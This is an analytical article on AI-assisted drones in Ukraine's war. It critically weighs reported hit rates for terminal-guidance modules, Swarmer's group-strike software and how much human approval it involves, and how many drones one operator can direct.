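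By his figures, target lock could at most have raised this team's hit rate from 43 percent to roughly 80 percent. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of sorties, and Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones accounted for at least another 6 percent. The estimate assumes that an onboard computer would have turned all of those losses into hits.

The gain from beating jammers would have been smaller. Some drones probably lost their link before the pilot had a target in view, so they had nothing to lock on to. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit but its charge failed to explode, which guidance can't fix. Experienced pilots also missed targets and flew into trees and power lines, and a computer might have prevented some of those failures. But after subtracting jamming, interference and duds, pilot errors and dead batteries together can account for only about a tenth of all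 sorties.

A team like this one therefore could not have tripled or quadrupled its hit rate. A gain that large would require a much lower starting rate, such as that of new pilots or of crews sent repeatedly against well-jammed targets.

### Company claims and the first counts

The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said in 2025 that the company's system had made drone strikes two to four times more effective while adding about 10 percent to the cost (Scroll.media, *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*). A colleague, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave the same range in 2026 in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, from razomua.media, calls the increase documented but relies on the company's claim.

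None of these statements includes the company's starting hit rate. Where the gain was fourfold, that rate can't have been above 25 percent, because the improved rate would then exceed 100 percent. Even doubling the rate that Jajcay recorded would give 86 percent. The company's range is plausible for inexperienced pilots or heavily jammed sectors, but it can't hold for every unit.

Actual counts for TFL-1 are tiny. According to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays a report in Le Monde, all ten launches in the first trials hit their targets, including some in places the pilot's radio could not reach. The result prompted an order for 30 more modules.

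Ten hits in ten trials are compatible with any true hit rate from about 69 to 100 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence interval. A drone with a true hit rate of 69 percent would still hit every time in about one in 40 sets of ten trials.

The 412th Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules. One of its pilots, call sign Jazz, said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. This count is also imprecise, with the same kind of interval running from 27 to 73 percent, but it comes from a user rather than the seller. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes the ten launches as trials and the 20 as combat uses.

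Harder conditions, different targets or less practised crews are more likely than luck to explain the difference between the trials and combat. If both sets of flights had the same underlying hit rate, a perfect ten in the trials and ten misses in combat would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Half is the better estimate of the hit rate at the front.

A hit rate of one half is more than three times the 10–15 percent that operators gave CSIS for most missions, but only slightly better than the 43 percent in Jajcay's statistics. Velhan doesn't report how often Nemesis' own pilots hit the same kinds of target without the module, which we would need to know to tell which comparison is fair.

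The makers of the Bumblebee claim a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent in a sales pamphlet that The New York Times obtained and DroneXL (2026) summarises. The reported claim does not include the number of attempts, so its precision is unknown. Fourteen hits out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate between 46 and 88 percent, while 700 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 67 and 73 percent. The drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, so the company may well have enough data for a precise figure, but buyers would still need to know which flights it counted.

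### Drones and dollars per hit

If every drone has the same probability p of hitting and each attempt is independent of the others, a crew needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. That is 6.7 drones at a 15 percent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The table adds the cost. It uses Jajcay's estimate of about $500 in materiel for a hand-flown sortie and adds 10 percent for guidance.

| Hit rate | How the drone flies its final approach | Origin of the rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
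|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | by hand | most missions, upper figure, CSIS | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| 43% | by hand | one team's statistics, Jajcay | 2.3 | $1,200 |
| 50% | by hand | highly skilled operators, upper figure, CSIS | 2.0 | $1,000 |
| 50% | target lock | first 20 combat strikes by Nemesis, Velhan | 2.0 | $1,100 |
| 75% | target lock | middle of the range in CSIS | 1.3 | $730 |

CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often achieve an objective that would otherwise take eight or nine. Eight or nine drones per hit implies a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, and one or two implies at least 50 percent. These rates fit the success rates in the same study, but the drone counts probably came from the same interviews. If so, they add little independent support.

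Averages understate the advantage of a high hit rate for a crew that must succeed on a particular day. Two drones with a 75 percent hit rate have a 94 percent chance of at least one hit. At a 15 percent hit rate, the crew would need 17 drones for the same chance.

In practice, attempts on the same target are rarely independent. Suppose half of all targets have a jammer that stops every hand-flown drone, and the other half have none and a hit rate of 30 percent. The average hit rate is 15 percent, but all 17 drones sent at a jammed target would fail. At Borysivka, two ordinary drones failed for the same reason before the Bumblebee got through. In such cases, a lock makes it possible to hit some targets that hand-flown drones can't, which an average hit rate doesn't show.

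The Ukrainian pilot Mex told Reuters in November 2025 about attacking what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. He said that without the additional guidance "we simply could not hit it" (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

If guidance adds 10 percent to the cost of a sortie, it breaks even once the hit rate rises by a tenth, for instance from 43 to a little over 47 percent. An army can therefore sensibly buy these modules in bulk without believing the 70–80 percent figure, so large orders are poor evidence that the figure is true.

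Andrii Chulyk, the head of Sine Engineering, put the price of a night-flying FPV drone with a pilot and target lock at about $700, and estimated that a swarming drone that finds and destroys targets itself would cost $2,000–3,000. At those prices, the swarming drone would have to replace three or four of the $700 drones to break even. His company argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, according to Euromaidan Press. Chulyk sells autonomy modules, so he has a commercial interest in that claim.

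### What counts as a hit?

Jajcay defined success, but most of the others did not. A drone that explodes against the side of a tank might count as a success under the "reasonable impact radius" that operators described to CSIS, even if the tank drives away.

A Bumblebee attack in April 2025 shows how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. One drone hit a Russian armoured vehicle covered in anti-drone protection, but the vehicle kept moving until a second drone immobilised it. The success rate per drone is 100 percent if every impact counts, but 50 percent if only disabling the vehicle counts.

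The choice of targets can bias the hit rate in either direction. Crews who reserve their guided drones for jammed or distant targets will record a lower rate than they would against typical targets, while makers who demonstrate the module on a lone truck in an open field will record a higher one. For a fair comparison, crews would have to assign guided and hand-flown drones at random to similar targets on the same days, and count every launch. Commanders are unlikely to run such an experiment during a battle, but units could at least publish both rates for the same sector and month.

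Nobody has published how often these systems lock on to the wrong thing. Defence Matters noted in 2025 that TFL-1 had no published false-lock rates or data on its resistance to particular jamming techniques. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

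A crew that counts a hit whenever the drone reaches the object it locked on to would record a strike on a decoy or a civilian minivan as a success. It would count as a failure only under a measure like Jajcay's, which also requires the drone to hit the right target.

Rewards may also affect what units report. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media reports that a target destroyed with a drone carrying The Fourth Law's guidance brings one extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias, or roughly $240. That buys at least two more modules. The bonus encourages crews to use guidance, as intended, but it also gives them a reason to credit the module when a pilot could have hit the target by hand.

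Hit rates change over time, so figures from early 2025 could now be too high or too low. In spring 2025 a Russian analyst, Aleksandr Lyubimov, wrote that there were no effective countermeasures against the Bumblebee and that he expected none soon. Russian soldiers said that they had to shoot it down. Onboard guidance makes jammers less useful but leaves the drone exposed to gunfire, nets and smoke, and the Russians have more reason to invest in these defences as the share of guided drones grows.

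### From "raw" technology to an official test

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said its performance was mediocre on the short-range drones used along the front. He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

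Three months later, Bohdan, a soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting, still described it in almost the same words. He told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it worked poorly against a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, head of the company A19Lab, thought fibre-optic cable had turned out far more effective. By November, companies and soldiers could choose from dozens of guidance systems, but people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed improvement.

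The September 2026 test addressed the two weaknesses the manufacturer had described. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed and were recommended for procurement.

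The ministry did not publish the number of hits, but the rules allow a rough estimate. To pass, a company had to hit with at least two thirds of its attempts. A system with a true hit rate of 50 percent would pass half the time, and one at 75 percent would pass about 84 percent of the time. If all seven systems had a true hit rate of 50 percent, at least six would pass in about one of every 16 such tests. The typical hit rate under these conditions was therefore probably above 50 percent.

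This is better evidence than a sales pamphlet because the buyer set the task, every company faced the same one, and one failed. Its main limitation is the setting. Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions jamming, decoys, smoke or other vehicles. The drones were multirotors of more than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg, so they were larger than many FPV drones at the front. Three attempts per company are too few to rank the systems. Nobody flew the same course by hand, so the test doesn't measure how much the lock improved the hit rate.

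Combat results are likely to be lower, as they were for TFL-1. A competent crew's hit rate will probably rise but not double, while the rate for novices and crews facing heavy jamming may well rise several-fold. A hit rate of 70–80 percent is believable for a good system against a vehicle in the open, but it is unproven as an average for guided drones across the front.

### How widely have units adopted it?

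The ambition Bondar described was for half of the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 to be guided, which would have meant about a million. The manufacturers' delivery figures fall well short of that. According to DroneXL, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules and X-Drone more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by the end of that year, together about 8 percent of the goal. Other companies' sales would raise the total, and Bondar warned that her count of 10,000 for 2024 might be much too low.

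Use has grown since then. About 20 brigades had The Fourth Law's module in November 2025, and the company later claimed that more than 50 units had it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Ukrainian forces now attack with more than 70 types of system that use AI and machine vision. LB.ua reports that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that soldiers can choose among 46 AI products on the state's Brave1 marketplace. These figures count units, suppliers and products rather than modules in use, and a single brigade may have anything from a few trial modules to thousands.

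According to the ministry, the number of successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. It gave neither the starting number nor the number of launches. Most of the increase must come from more flights, because even a January hit rate of 15 percent could have risen only 6.7-fold before reaching 100 percent. The tenfold rise is therefore good evidence that the technology spread, but little evidence of its accuracy.

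The longer-range Hornet has changed expert opinion most. In May 2026 Nick Brown of Janes said Ukraine could launch hundreds of these drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets there. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War argued that Ukraine's growing drone capabilities were helping to push Russian supply lines farther back. Teslova (2026) relays both statements from the BBC in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. Both are consistent with the institute's caution a year earlier, since the manufacturer it quoted already thought guidance worked better on fixed-wing drones.

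An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI target selection and recognition is visible in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units show. But units choose which videos to publish and seldom publish misses.

Axe makes the strongest claim, that AI guidance largely solved the jamming problem that had frustrated Jajcay. That may be nearly true for drones that can lock on before they enter the jammed zone. But AI guidance does not help a pilot who loses the video feed several kilometres before the drone can lock on, and in September 2026 many Ukrainian units were still paying for fibre-optic cable to prevent that loss.

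## How did one Ukrainian operator run a group strike with Swarmer's software?

Terminal guidance steers a drone only in the last seconds of an attack, so a pilot still has to fly each one to the target. Swarmer's software automates more of the flight. In a typical mission, one operator gave three drones a zone to search and a command to engage, and the software chose which drone would drop its bombs and when. It is less clear whether a person confirmed the target before the bombs fell.

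The Wall Street Journal made these missions public on 2 September 2025 in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. A senior Ukrainian officer and Swarmer told the newspaper that Ukraine had carried out swarm attacks for much of the past year. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

### From the target zone to the bombs

The article, which Slashdot quotes at length under the same title, opens with three drones that flew to a Russian position one night and "decided among themselves exactly when to strike". It then gives the officer's description of a common type of operation against a trench. The two accounts are consistent, but the step-by-step detail comes from the officer's description and may not match that night's attack exactly.

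The officer describes a group of one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs. The operator assigns them a zone to search for an enemy position and gives the order to attack it. The reconnaissance drone plots a route for the bombers to fly. Once they are on their way, the software determines which one releases its bombs over the trench and when.

The bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), Ukrainska Pravda's summary of the Journal's report. If each drone carries that many, two could drop 50.

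Unlike the drones in the dives described earlier, the bomber doesn't crash into its target, so it can fly home and attack again. Timing is also much easier against a trench than against a truck, because the trench doesn't move. A bomber that arrives half a minute late can still hit the trench, although the soldiers in it may have taken cover.

Ukrainian forces began using the software to lay mines around autumn 2024, and only later used it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Minelaying is more predictable than a strike because a crew can choose the locations before take-off and the drones don't have to find an enemy.

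The officer said his unit had used the software in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown as many as eight together in combat. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the company had tested the software with up to 25 drones, and Cherevko reports that it was preparing to test 100.

### Three people instead of nine

One operator directs the drones as part of a crew. Cherevko lists three members, a planner, a navigator and an operator, and says a conventional setup would need nine people. Under RSI Europe's rule of a separate three-person team for each FPV drone, nine people would make up three crews.

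The crew is therefore two thirds smaller, with one person per drone instead of three. If the same three people could handle eight drones, they would do the work of 24. This is an extrapolation, and a larger group might need a second navigator or someone to watch for faults.

The list also leaves out the explosives engineer, although somebody has to load the bombs onto Swarmer's quadcopters. Either one of the three people does this before take-off, or the count covers only those who plan and fly the mission, in which case the reduction in crew is smaller than two thirds.

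Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes one operator directing many drones that would otherwise each need a pilot. Needing fewer pilots is the most important saving for Ukraine, which is short of them. The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often each one needs attention.

Swarm drones cost more than ordinary ones, and Cherevko notes that their price may limit large purchases. The extra cost is easier to justify on a reusable bomber than on an FPV drone that explodes on its first successful flight.

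### What the software divides among the drones

According to the Journal, the reconnaissance drone supplies the route to the trench. During the flight, the software works out the order in which the bombers attack, when they release their bombs, and what to do if a drone can't continue. Pilots would otherwise make all these decisions by talking to one another.

A program would need only a few fixed rules to decide which of two bombers to send. It could compare their positions, remaining charge and remaining bombs, and choose the one that is better placed. Finding a trench in a camera image is much harder, but the drones could still divide the attack among themselves if a person found the trench for them.

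The Journal mentions only that the group can adapt if a drone runs out of battery, so this example of how the division of tasks helps is hypothetical. Bomber A is due to attack first and bomber B second, but a headwind has drained A's battery. Bomber A needs 12 minutes to reach the trench and fly home but has enough charge for only nine.

With two hand-flown drones, A's pilot would notice the low battery and tell the other crew, and B's pilot would change his plan. Under a simple pre-programmed sequence, B might use up its own battery circling while it waited for A to finish an attack that A could no longer make.

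Software that reassigns tasks in flight shares drone A's condition with the other drones. A turns back, and B attacks first in its place. The operator doesn't have to take over either drone or work out a new order.

But B can't replace the bombs that A was carrying. The trench will now be hit by at most 25 bombs instead of the planned 50, and the operator may have to decide whether the attack is still worth making. In a group of eight with one reconnaissance drone and seven bombers, losing one bomber would remove only a seventh of the bombs.

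Losing the reconnaissance drone could be worse. If it goes down before the group has a route, a bomber can replace it only if that bomber has a suitable camera and can do reconnaissance. If it goes down later, the bombers may already have the information they need. A group of three has no spare reconnaissance drone, so the software's ability to adapt depends heavily on which drone fails and when.

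### Coordination without a published method

Swarmer has not disclosed how its software allocates these tasks. Robotics has two broad approaches. In one, a single computer, on the ground or on a lead drone, collects reports from the whole group and assigns each drone its task. In the other, each drone calculates how well suited it is to a task and shares the result with the others, and the most suitable drone takes the task.

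If a single computer coordinates the group, the drones need a substitute when that computer or its link fails. If the drones divide the tasks among themselves, no single failure stops the process, but two drones that lose contact with each other may both take the same task. Kupriienko's remark that the drones "work together" fits either approach.

Cherevko reports that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. This is a small clue, because an overload could happen under both approaches but becomes much more likely as a group grows if every drone exchanges messages with every other.

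A group of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three drones make 3 pairs, eight make 28, 25 make 300, and 100 make 4,950. Going from the usual three-drone mission to the planned 100-drone test would multiply the number of drones by about 33 and the number of pairs by 1,650. A method that works for three drones may be useless for 100, and a successful test with 25 is fairly weak evidence of how the method would perform in combat or with larger groups.

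Short distances between the drones make their communications harder to jam, as Cherevko also notes. In open air, radio signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a drone 100 metres away arrives 2,500 times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter 5 km away. A jammer has to overcome this stronger signal to stop the drones from coordinating.

The operator's own link has no such advantage. If the operator has to see the trench before giving the command to engage, jamming can still stop the attack by cutting the video. The claim that swarming resists jamming is strongest if the command came earlier, because the drones could then carry on without the link, but the operator might be unable to call them back.

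### STYX, MINAS and TRIDENT

Swarmer sells its software in three parts. BriefGlance's *From Ukraine's Frontlines to Wall Street* describes STYX as a command-and-control system for planning missions, MINAS as the layer for autonomy and collaboration, and TRIDENT as an onboard operating system for basic functions such as networking and encryption.

Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026) lists the same three products. It calls STYX "AI Command & Control" and TRIDENT an "Embedded Drone OS". The software is meant to work with drones from any manufacturer, so a unit could combine a reconnaissance drone from one maker with bombers from another.

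In the trench attack, the crew would presumably mark the target zone in STYX. MINAS would then divide the work among the three drones, while TRIDENT carried their messages and connected the software to each drone. These descriptions don't explain how MINAS chooses which bomber attacks first, or what STYX shows the operator before he gives the command.

BriefGlance also writes that "a single operator or an AI commander" could direct the drones. In the Journal's account, a human operator directed them. Using an AI commander would be a large further step, and BriefGlance's phrase is not evidence that any Ukrainian unit has done so.

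### Who finds the target, and who approves it?

The Journal writes that the operator gives the drones "the command to engage when it is spotted", which can mean two things. Someone may spot the trench in the reconnaissance drone's video, and the operator then orders the attack. Or the operator may give a standing order at the start, and the drones attack as soon as their software finds a position in the zone.

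The same three drones could make the same flight and drop the same bombs in both cases. But in the first, a person approves an attack on one particular trench, while in the second, the approval covers whatever the software classifies as an enemy position inside the zone.

Kupriienko's own summary, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", suggests the first case, because an operator who gives the drones a zone to search has not yet set a target. But he may have used "target" loosely, or been describing missions in which the crew already knew where the trench was.

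News outlets that retold the story resolved this differently. Cherevko's headline says the drones "autonomously locate and strike targets". In the text, the operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located, and then one of the drones identifies it. Ukrainian News' *Ukraine uses dozens of drones controlled by artificial intelligence on front* also says the reconnaissance drone determines the target.

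The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* follows the Journal more closely, reporting that a human marks the area to attack and the drones work out when and how to attack it. Khomenko, in *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms, WSJ Reports*, writes that the software lets drones identify targets and that human oversight is minimal.

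Daily Caller News Foundation's *AI Drone ‘Swarms’ Unleashed On Ukraine Battlefields, Marking New Era Of Warfare* attributes the most autonomy to the drones, saying they determined where to strike "without human input". That contradicts the Journal's text, in which the operator supplies both the zone and the command. The drones determine on their own when to release the bombs and which drone does it.

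| Account | The operator's part | The drones' part |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, quoting the Journal | gives a target zone and the command to engage | map the route, settle which one releases and when |
| Cherevko | designates a search area and commands an attack once the target is located | identify the target, plot the route, time the release |
| The Decoder | marks the area to be attacked | settle timing and method |
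| Ukrainian News | — | determine the target, lay the route |
| Khomenko | minimal oversight | identify targets, coordinate, adapt |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | no input on where to strike | determine where to strike |

A dash means that the account's description of the typical mission doesn't specify that part. All six accounts trace back to the same article, so the three in which the drones identify the target don't independently confirm that claim.

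A person probably recognised the trench, at least in most of these missions. Automatic target recognition was still unreliable in 2025, and trenches are hard for it to identify at night because they have no fixed shape and are often camouflaged. A crew of three can easily watch the video from one reconnaissance drone. Many trenches were probably also on Ukrainian maps long before the drones took off.

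The other reading is still possible. The officer described a zone in which the drones look for a position, and a crew that always knew the exact trench would hardly need a search zone. The officer or Swarmer could settle the question by saying whether the drones wait for a person after they find something, and what they do if the link is down at that moment.

### Is a group of three a swarm?

If the officer's description is right, his three drones are a swarm in the strict sense despite their small number, because the bombers take their route from the reconnaissance drone and divide the attack among themselves without a separate order for each. An OODA Loop brief that excerpts the Journal's article similarly defines a swarm as drones that communicate and coordinate with each other after launch.

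An uneventful flight can't prove this, because three drones following a timetable prepared on the ground might arrive, drop their bombs in turn and leave in the same way. The difference appears when something goes wrong, such as the low battery described above. A video of one bomber taking over from another in mid-flight would be much better evidence than any number of smooth attacks.

The only evidence so far is the word of one officer and the company. The officer is more credible because he described modest use, three drones at a time, and acknowledged that the larger groups belonged to other units. Kupriienko is less credible because he sells the software, although the test numbers he gave were also fairly modest.

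In its retelling, Ukrainian News put "dozens of drones" in the headline, several times the largest group the officer mentioned. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* mentions dozens or even thousands, but only as something the technology could make possible, as the Journal's military experts did. Khomenko calls Ukraine the first military in history to use AI-controlled swarms in battle, while the Journal's analysts spoke only of the first *known routine* use.

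### From a hundred uses to 100,000 missions

The officer's unit used the software more than a hundred times in about a year, or roughly twice a week. If the group usually had three drones, that is a little over 300 drone flights.

Reported totals for the company as a whole are far larger. Straight Arrow News reports more than 10,000 missions for STYX and MINAS. In 2026 Mintz, the law firm that represented Swarmer when it went public, wrote that drones "powered by Swarmer's AI" had flown over 100,000 combat missions.

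If each of those 100,000 missions were a group strike, it would take about 1,000 units working for a year at the officer's pace. If a three-drone attack counts as three missions, it would still take more than 300. For comparison, about 20 brigades had The Fourth Law's guidance module, a far cheaper and simpler product, in November 2025. Some units may fly much more often than the officer's, but hardly often enough to account for the difference.

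The count therefore probably includes many flights by single drones. Mintz's sentence is about drones, and a drone can run Swarmer's software without belonging to a group. Renaissance Capital (2026), a firm that follows stock-market listings, describes TRIDENT as Swarmer's core product and says it supports varying levels of autonomy, depending on the mission. A pilot could fly a single drone by hand with TRIDENT, and the flight might still count as a mission.

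"Combat mission" is also broader than "strike", since it could include reconnaissance and the mine-laying that Ukrainian forces began with. Neither total alone shows how many missions involved two or more drones, how many ended in an attack, or how many had the software rather than the crew divide the work.

The starting dates support the same conclusion. Renaissance Capital dates the platform's first combat use to 2023, without saying where, while the Journal dates the first use of Swarmer's technology, for mines, to about a year before September 2025. Both can be right if units flew with some part of the software for a year or so before any group mission. The total would then include early flights that did not involve swarms.

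Swarmer's business model makes its reach harder to judge. According to Quartr's summary of the February 2026 filing, the company mainly licenses its software to drone manufacturers and firms that assemble complete systems, and charges per unit. Armed forces are the end users, but only some sales go directly to governments. A manufacturer may therefore pay for a licence for a drone that its crew never flies in a group.

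The number of paid licences would be a useful upper limit on how many drones could take part in a group. It would be more informative than the mission total, because one bomber that returns safely can fly dozens of missions. The best measure would be the number of attacks per month in which one operator directed at least two armed drones.

Investors' interest in Swarmer is little evidence of how much its software is used at the front. The company, which the Journal called a local Ukrainian company, is now based in Austin, Texas. It raised $2.7 million in 2024 and more than six times as much, $17.25 million before costs, in its 2026 share sale. Renaissance Capital calculated that the sale price of $5 a share, the middle of the announced range, valued the whole company at $117 million. Buyers at that price were betting on future sales, perhaps to armies other than Ukraine's.

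Independent researchers saw much less activity than the mission totals suggest. CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine in March 2025, though by the Journal's dates the officer's unit had probably been using the software for months by then. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a few units flying three drones twice a week without publicising it would have been easy to miss or mistake for experiments.

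A year later, The Economist judged that Ukrainian swarming systems were in use on a small scale, which fits the officer's account well. It also fits a total of 100,000 missions, if most of those missions used a single drone.

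## How many drones can one person direct in a strike?

In reported combat use, one person has directed from three to about eight drones. Operators using Swarmer's software usually directed three, though some units flew as many as eight together. Pilots in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, each direct up to five. Figures of ten or more come from tests. In Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones, with roughly one pilot for each.

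These numbers differ mainly because some drones need a person's attention for much longer than others. The number also depends on whether several drones need attention at once.

### Three ways to count

Reports mix up the number of drones per operator, the number per crew member and the number attacking at once. The number per operator is the span of control, and it measures how much the software increases what one pilot can do. The number per crew member matters more to a commander who is short of soldiers, and the number attacking at once matters more to the people under attack.

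Swarmer's usual mission used three drones and a crew of three, one of whom operated all the drones. That is three drones per operator but only one per crew member. At most two drones could attack together, because the third carried no bombs. Compared with giving each drone its own three-person crew, the software tripled both ratios, though one can rise without the other.

The number of drones one pilot directs does not determine how many people a strike needs. If each Lasar's Group bomber needs a pilot and two people to load and launch it, five bombers take 15 people with separate pilots and 11 with a shared one. Sharing a pilot raises the span of control fivefold, but it raises the number of drones per crew member only from 0.33 to 0.45. If the bombers leave one after another and the same two people can prepare them all, the five bombers need only three people, including the pilot.

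The number of drones in an attack is weak evidence of how many each person directed. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. But each pilot could have flown only one drone at a time. If all the drones were in the air at once, that would have required 900 to 1,200 people in three-person crews. If each crew flew four drones one after another during the day, 225 to 300 people would have been enough.

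One person can easily launch many drones if they all follow preset routes. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls a hundred such drones a large salvo rather than a swarm. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) envisages one operator using a mission-planning app to send tens of fixed-wing drones on long-range strikes. In both cases, someone chooses the targets before launch, so the drones need little or no attention on the way. Directing several drones is harder when a person still has to do something for each one near the target.

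### The estimate and its assumptions

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot can work unattended and how much time its operator has to spend on it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give a simple version:

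N = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore it. If each robot can be left for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others while the first works alone, for a total of four.

A pilot flying an FPV drone by hand can't leave it for even a few seconds, so its neglect time is almost zero. Even a faster pilot could therefore direct only one drone (N = 1), which matches RSI Europe's rule of one team per drone.

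The estimate assumes that the robots are alike and independent, so none can take over another's job or affect another's performance. It also assumes that they need attention at convenient times. Crandall and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

Neglect time depends on the target as well as the drone, because the target affects what people judge to be acceptable performance. A bomber that circles for ten minutes until its pilot is free may still be performing well if its target is a building. If the target is a truck that will have left by then, the mission fails.

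In a mixed group, each drone must be able to work alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. The reconnaissance drone would be the hardest to leave alone in Swarmer's group. If someone has to watch its video constantly until an enemy position appears, either the bombers must need nothing from the operator during the search or another crew member must watch the video.

### Five bombers for one pilot

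Lasar's Group is the best case for testing the estimate because its flights divide clearly into a long transit and a short attack. Euromaidan Press, citing the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, reports that targets can be 35 to 60 km from the launch point, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. A mass raid used to need one pilot per bomber. The group now uses route-planning software that lets one pilot direct up to five, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

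With a neglect time of 25 minutes and an assumed interaction time of five minutes, the estimate is 1 + 25/5 = 6 drones. That is close to the reported five drones, but the estimate is sensitive to the interaction time, and five minutes is a guess at what "a few" means. The table rounds the estimates down to whole drones.

| Time per strike | Estimated span | Share of the pilot's time taken by five bombers |
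|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 9 | 54% |
| 4 minutes | 7 | 69% |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 83% |
| 6 minutes | 5 | 97% |

At the estimated limit, the pilot is almost never free. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, a pilot could comfortably manage five bombers if each strike took four minutes, but not if it took five.

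The neglect time is uncertain too. A bomber that covers 35 km in 25 minutes would need about 43 minutes to cover 60 km, which raises the estimate from six bombers to nine. If the pilot can also ignore the bomber while it flies home, lands and waits for its next load, the neglect time is at least 50 minutes and the estimate rises to 11.

Lasar's Group may therefore have stopped at five because it had too few bombers, loading crews or radio channels for more, or because its commanders wanted to leave the pilot some slack. The estimate shows that one pilot could plausibly direct five bombers, but not that five is the most a pilot could manage.

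### When several drones need attention at once

The estimate assumes that the drones need the pilot one at a time. If six bombers arrive together and each needs five minutes of the pilot's attention, the second waits five minutes and the last waits 25, and the average wait across all six is 12.5 minutes. If they arrive five minutes apart, none of them waits, although the pilot's total work is still 30 minutes.

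Pilots in Lasar's Group fly the bombing runs one after another, so drones don't queue for a pilot's attention. In a raid by five bombers, only one attacks at a time. This takes fewer pilots but can't overwhelm a defence the way five simultaneous attacks might.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the estimate by putting it next to interaction time:

N = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

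If transit takes 25 minutes and each strike takes five, an average wait of five more minutes cuts the number of drones one operator can direct from six to three. The wait includes time in the queue and the time before the operator notices that a drone needs him.

They measured both in a simulation. Twelve people, nine of whom had flown aircraft, each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the simulation, gave the orders to arm and fire. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and an average of 264 seconds because the participant hadn't noticed that they needed anything. Participants sometimes forgot to fire, leaving a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to turn it away.

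Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one person could direct by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much was automated. The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds. The largest came with a version that flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them, such as postponing an attack. Participants became so absorbed in trying to improve the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

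The same reductions would cut the six bombers above to between two and four. But Cummings and Mitchell had only three participants for each version of the software, and they warn against applying specific results to other settings. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real strike. A pilot in Lasar's Group knows roughly when each bomber will arrive and deals with them in order, so he should be surprised less often. It is believable that one pilot could look after five bombers on a night when everything goes to plan, but much less certain that he could if two of them developed faults while a third was over its target.

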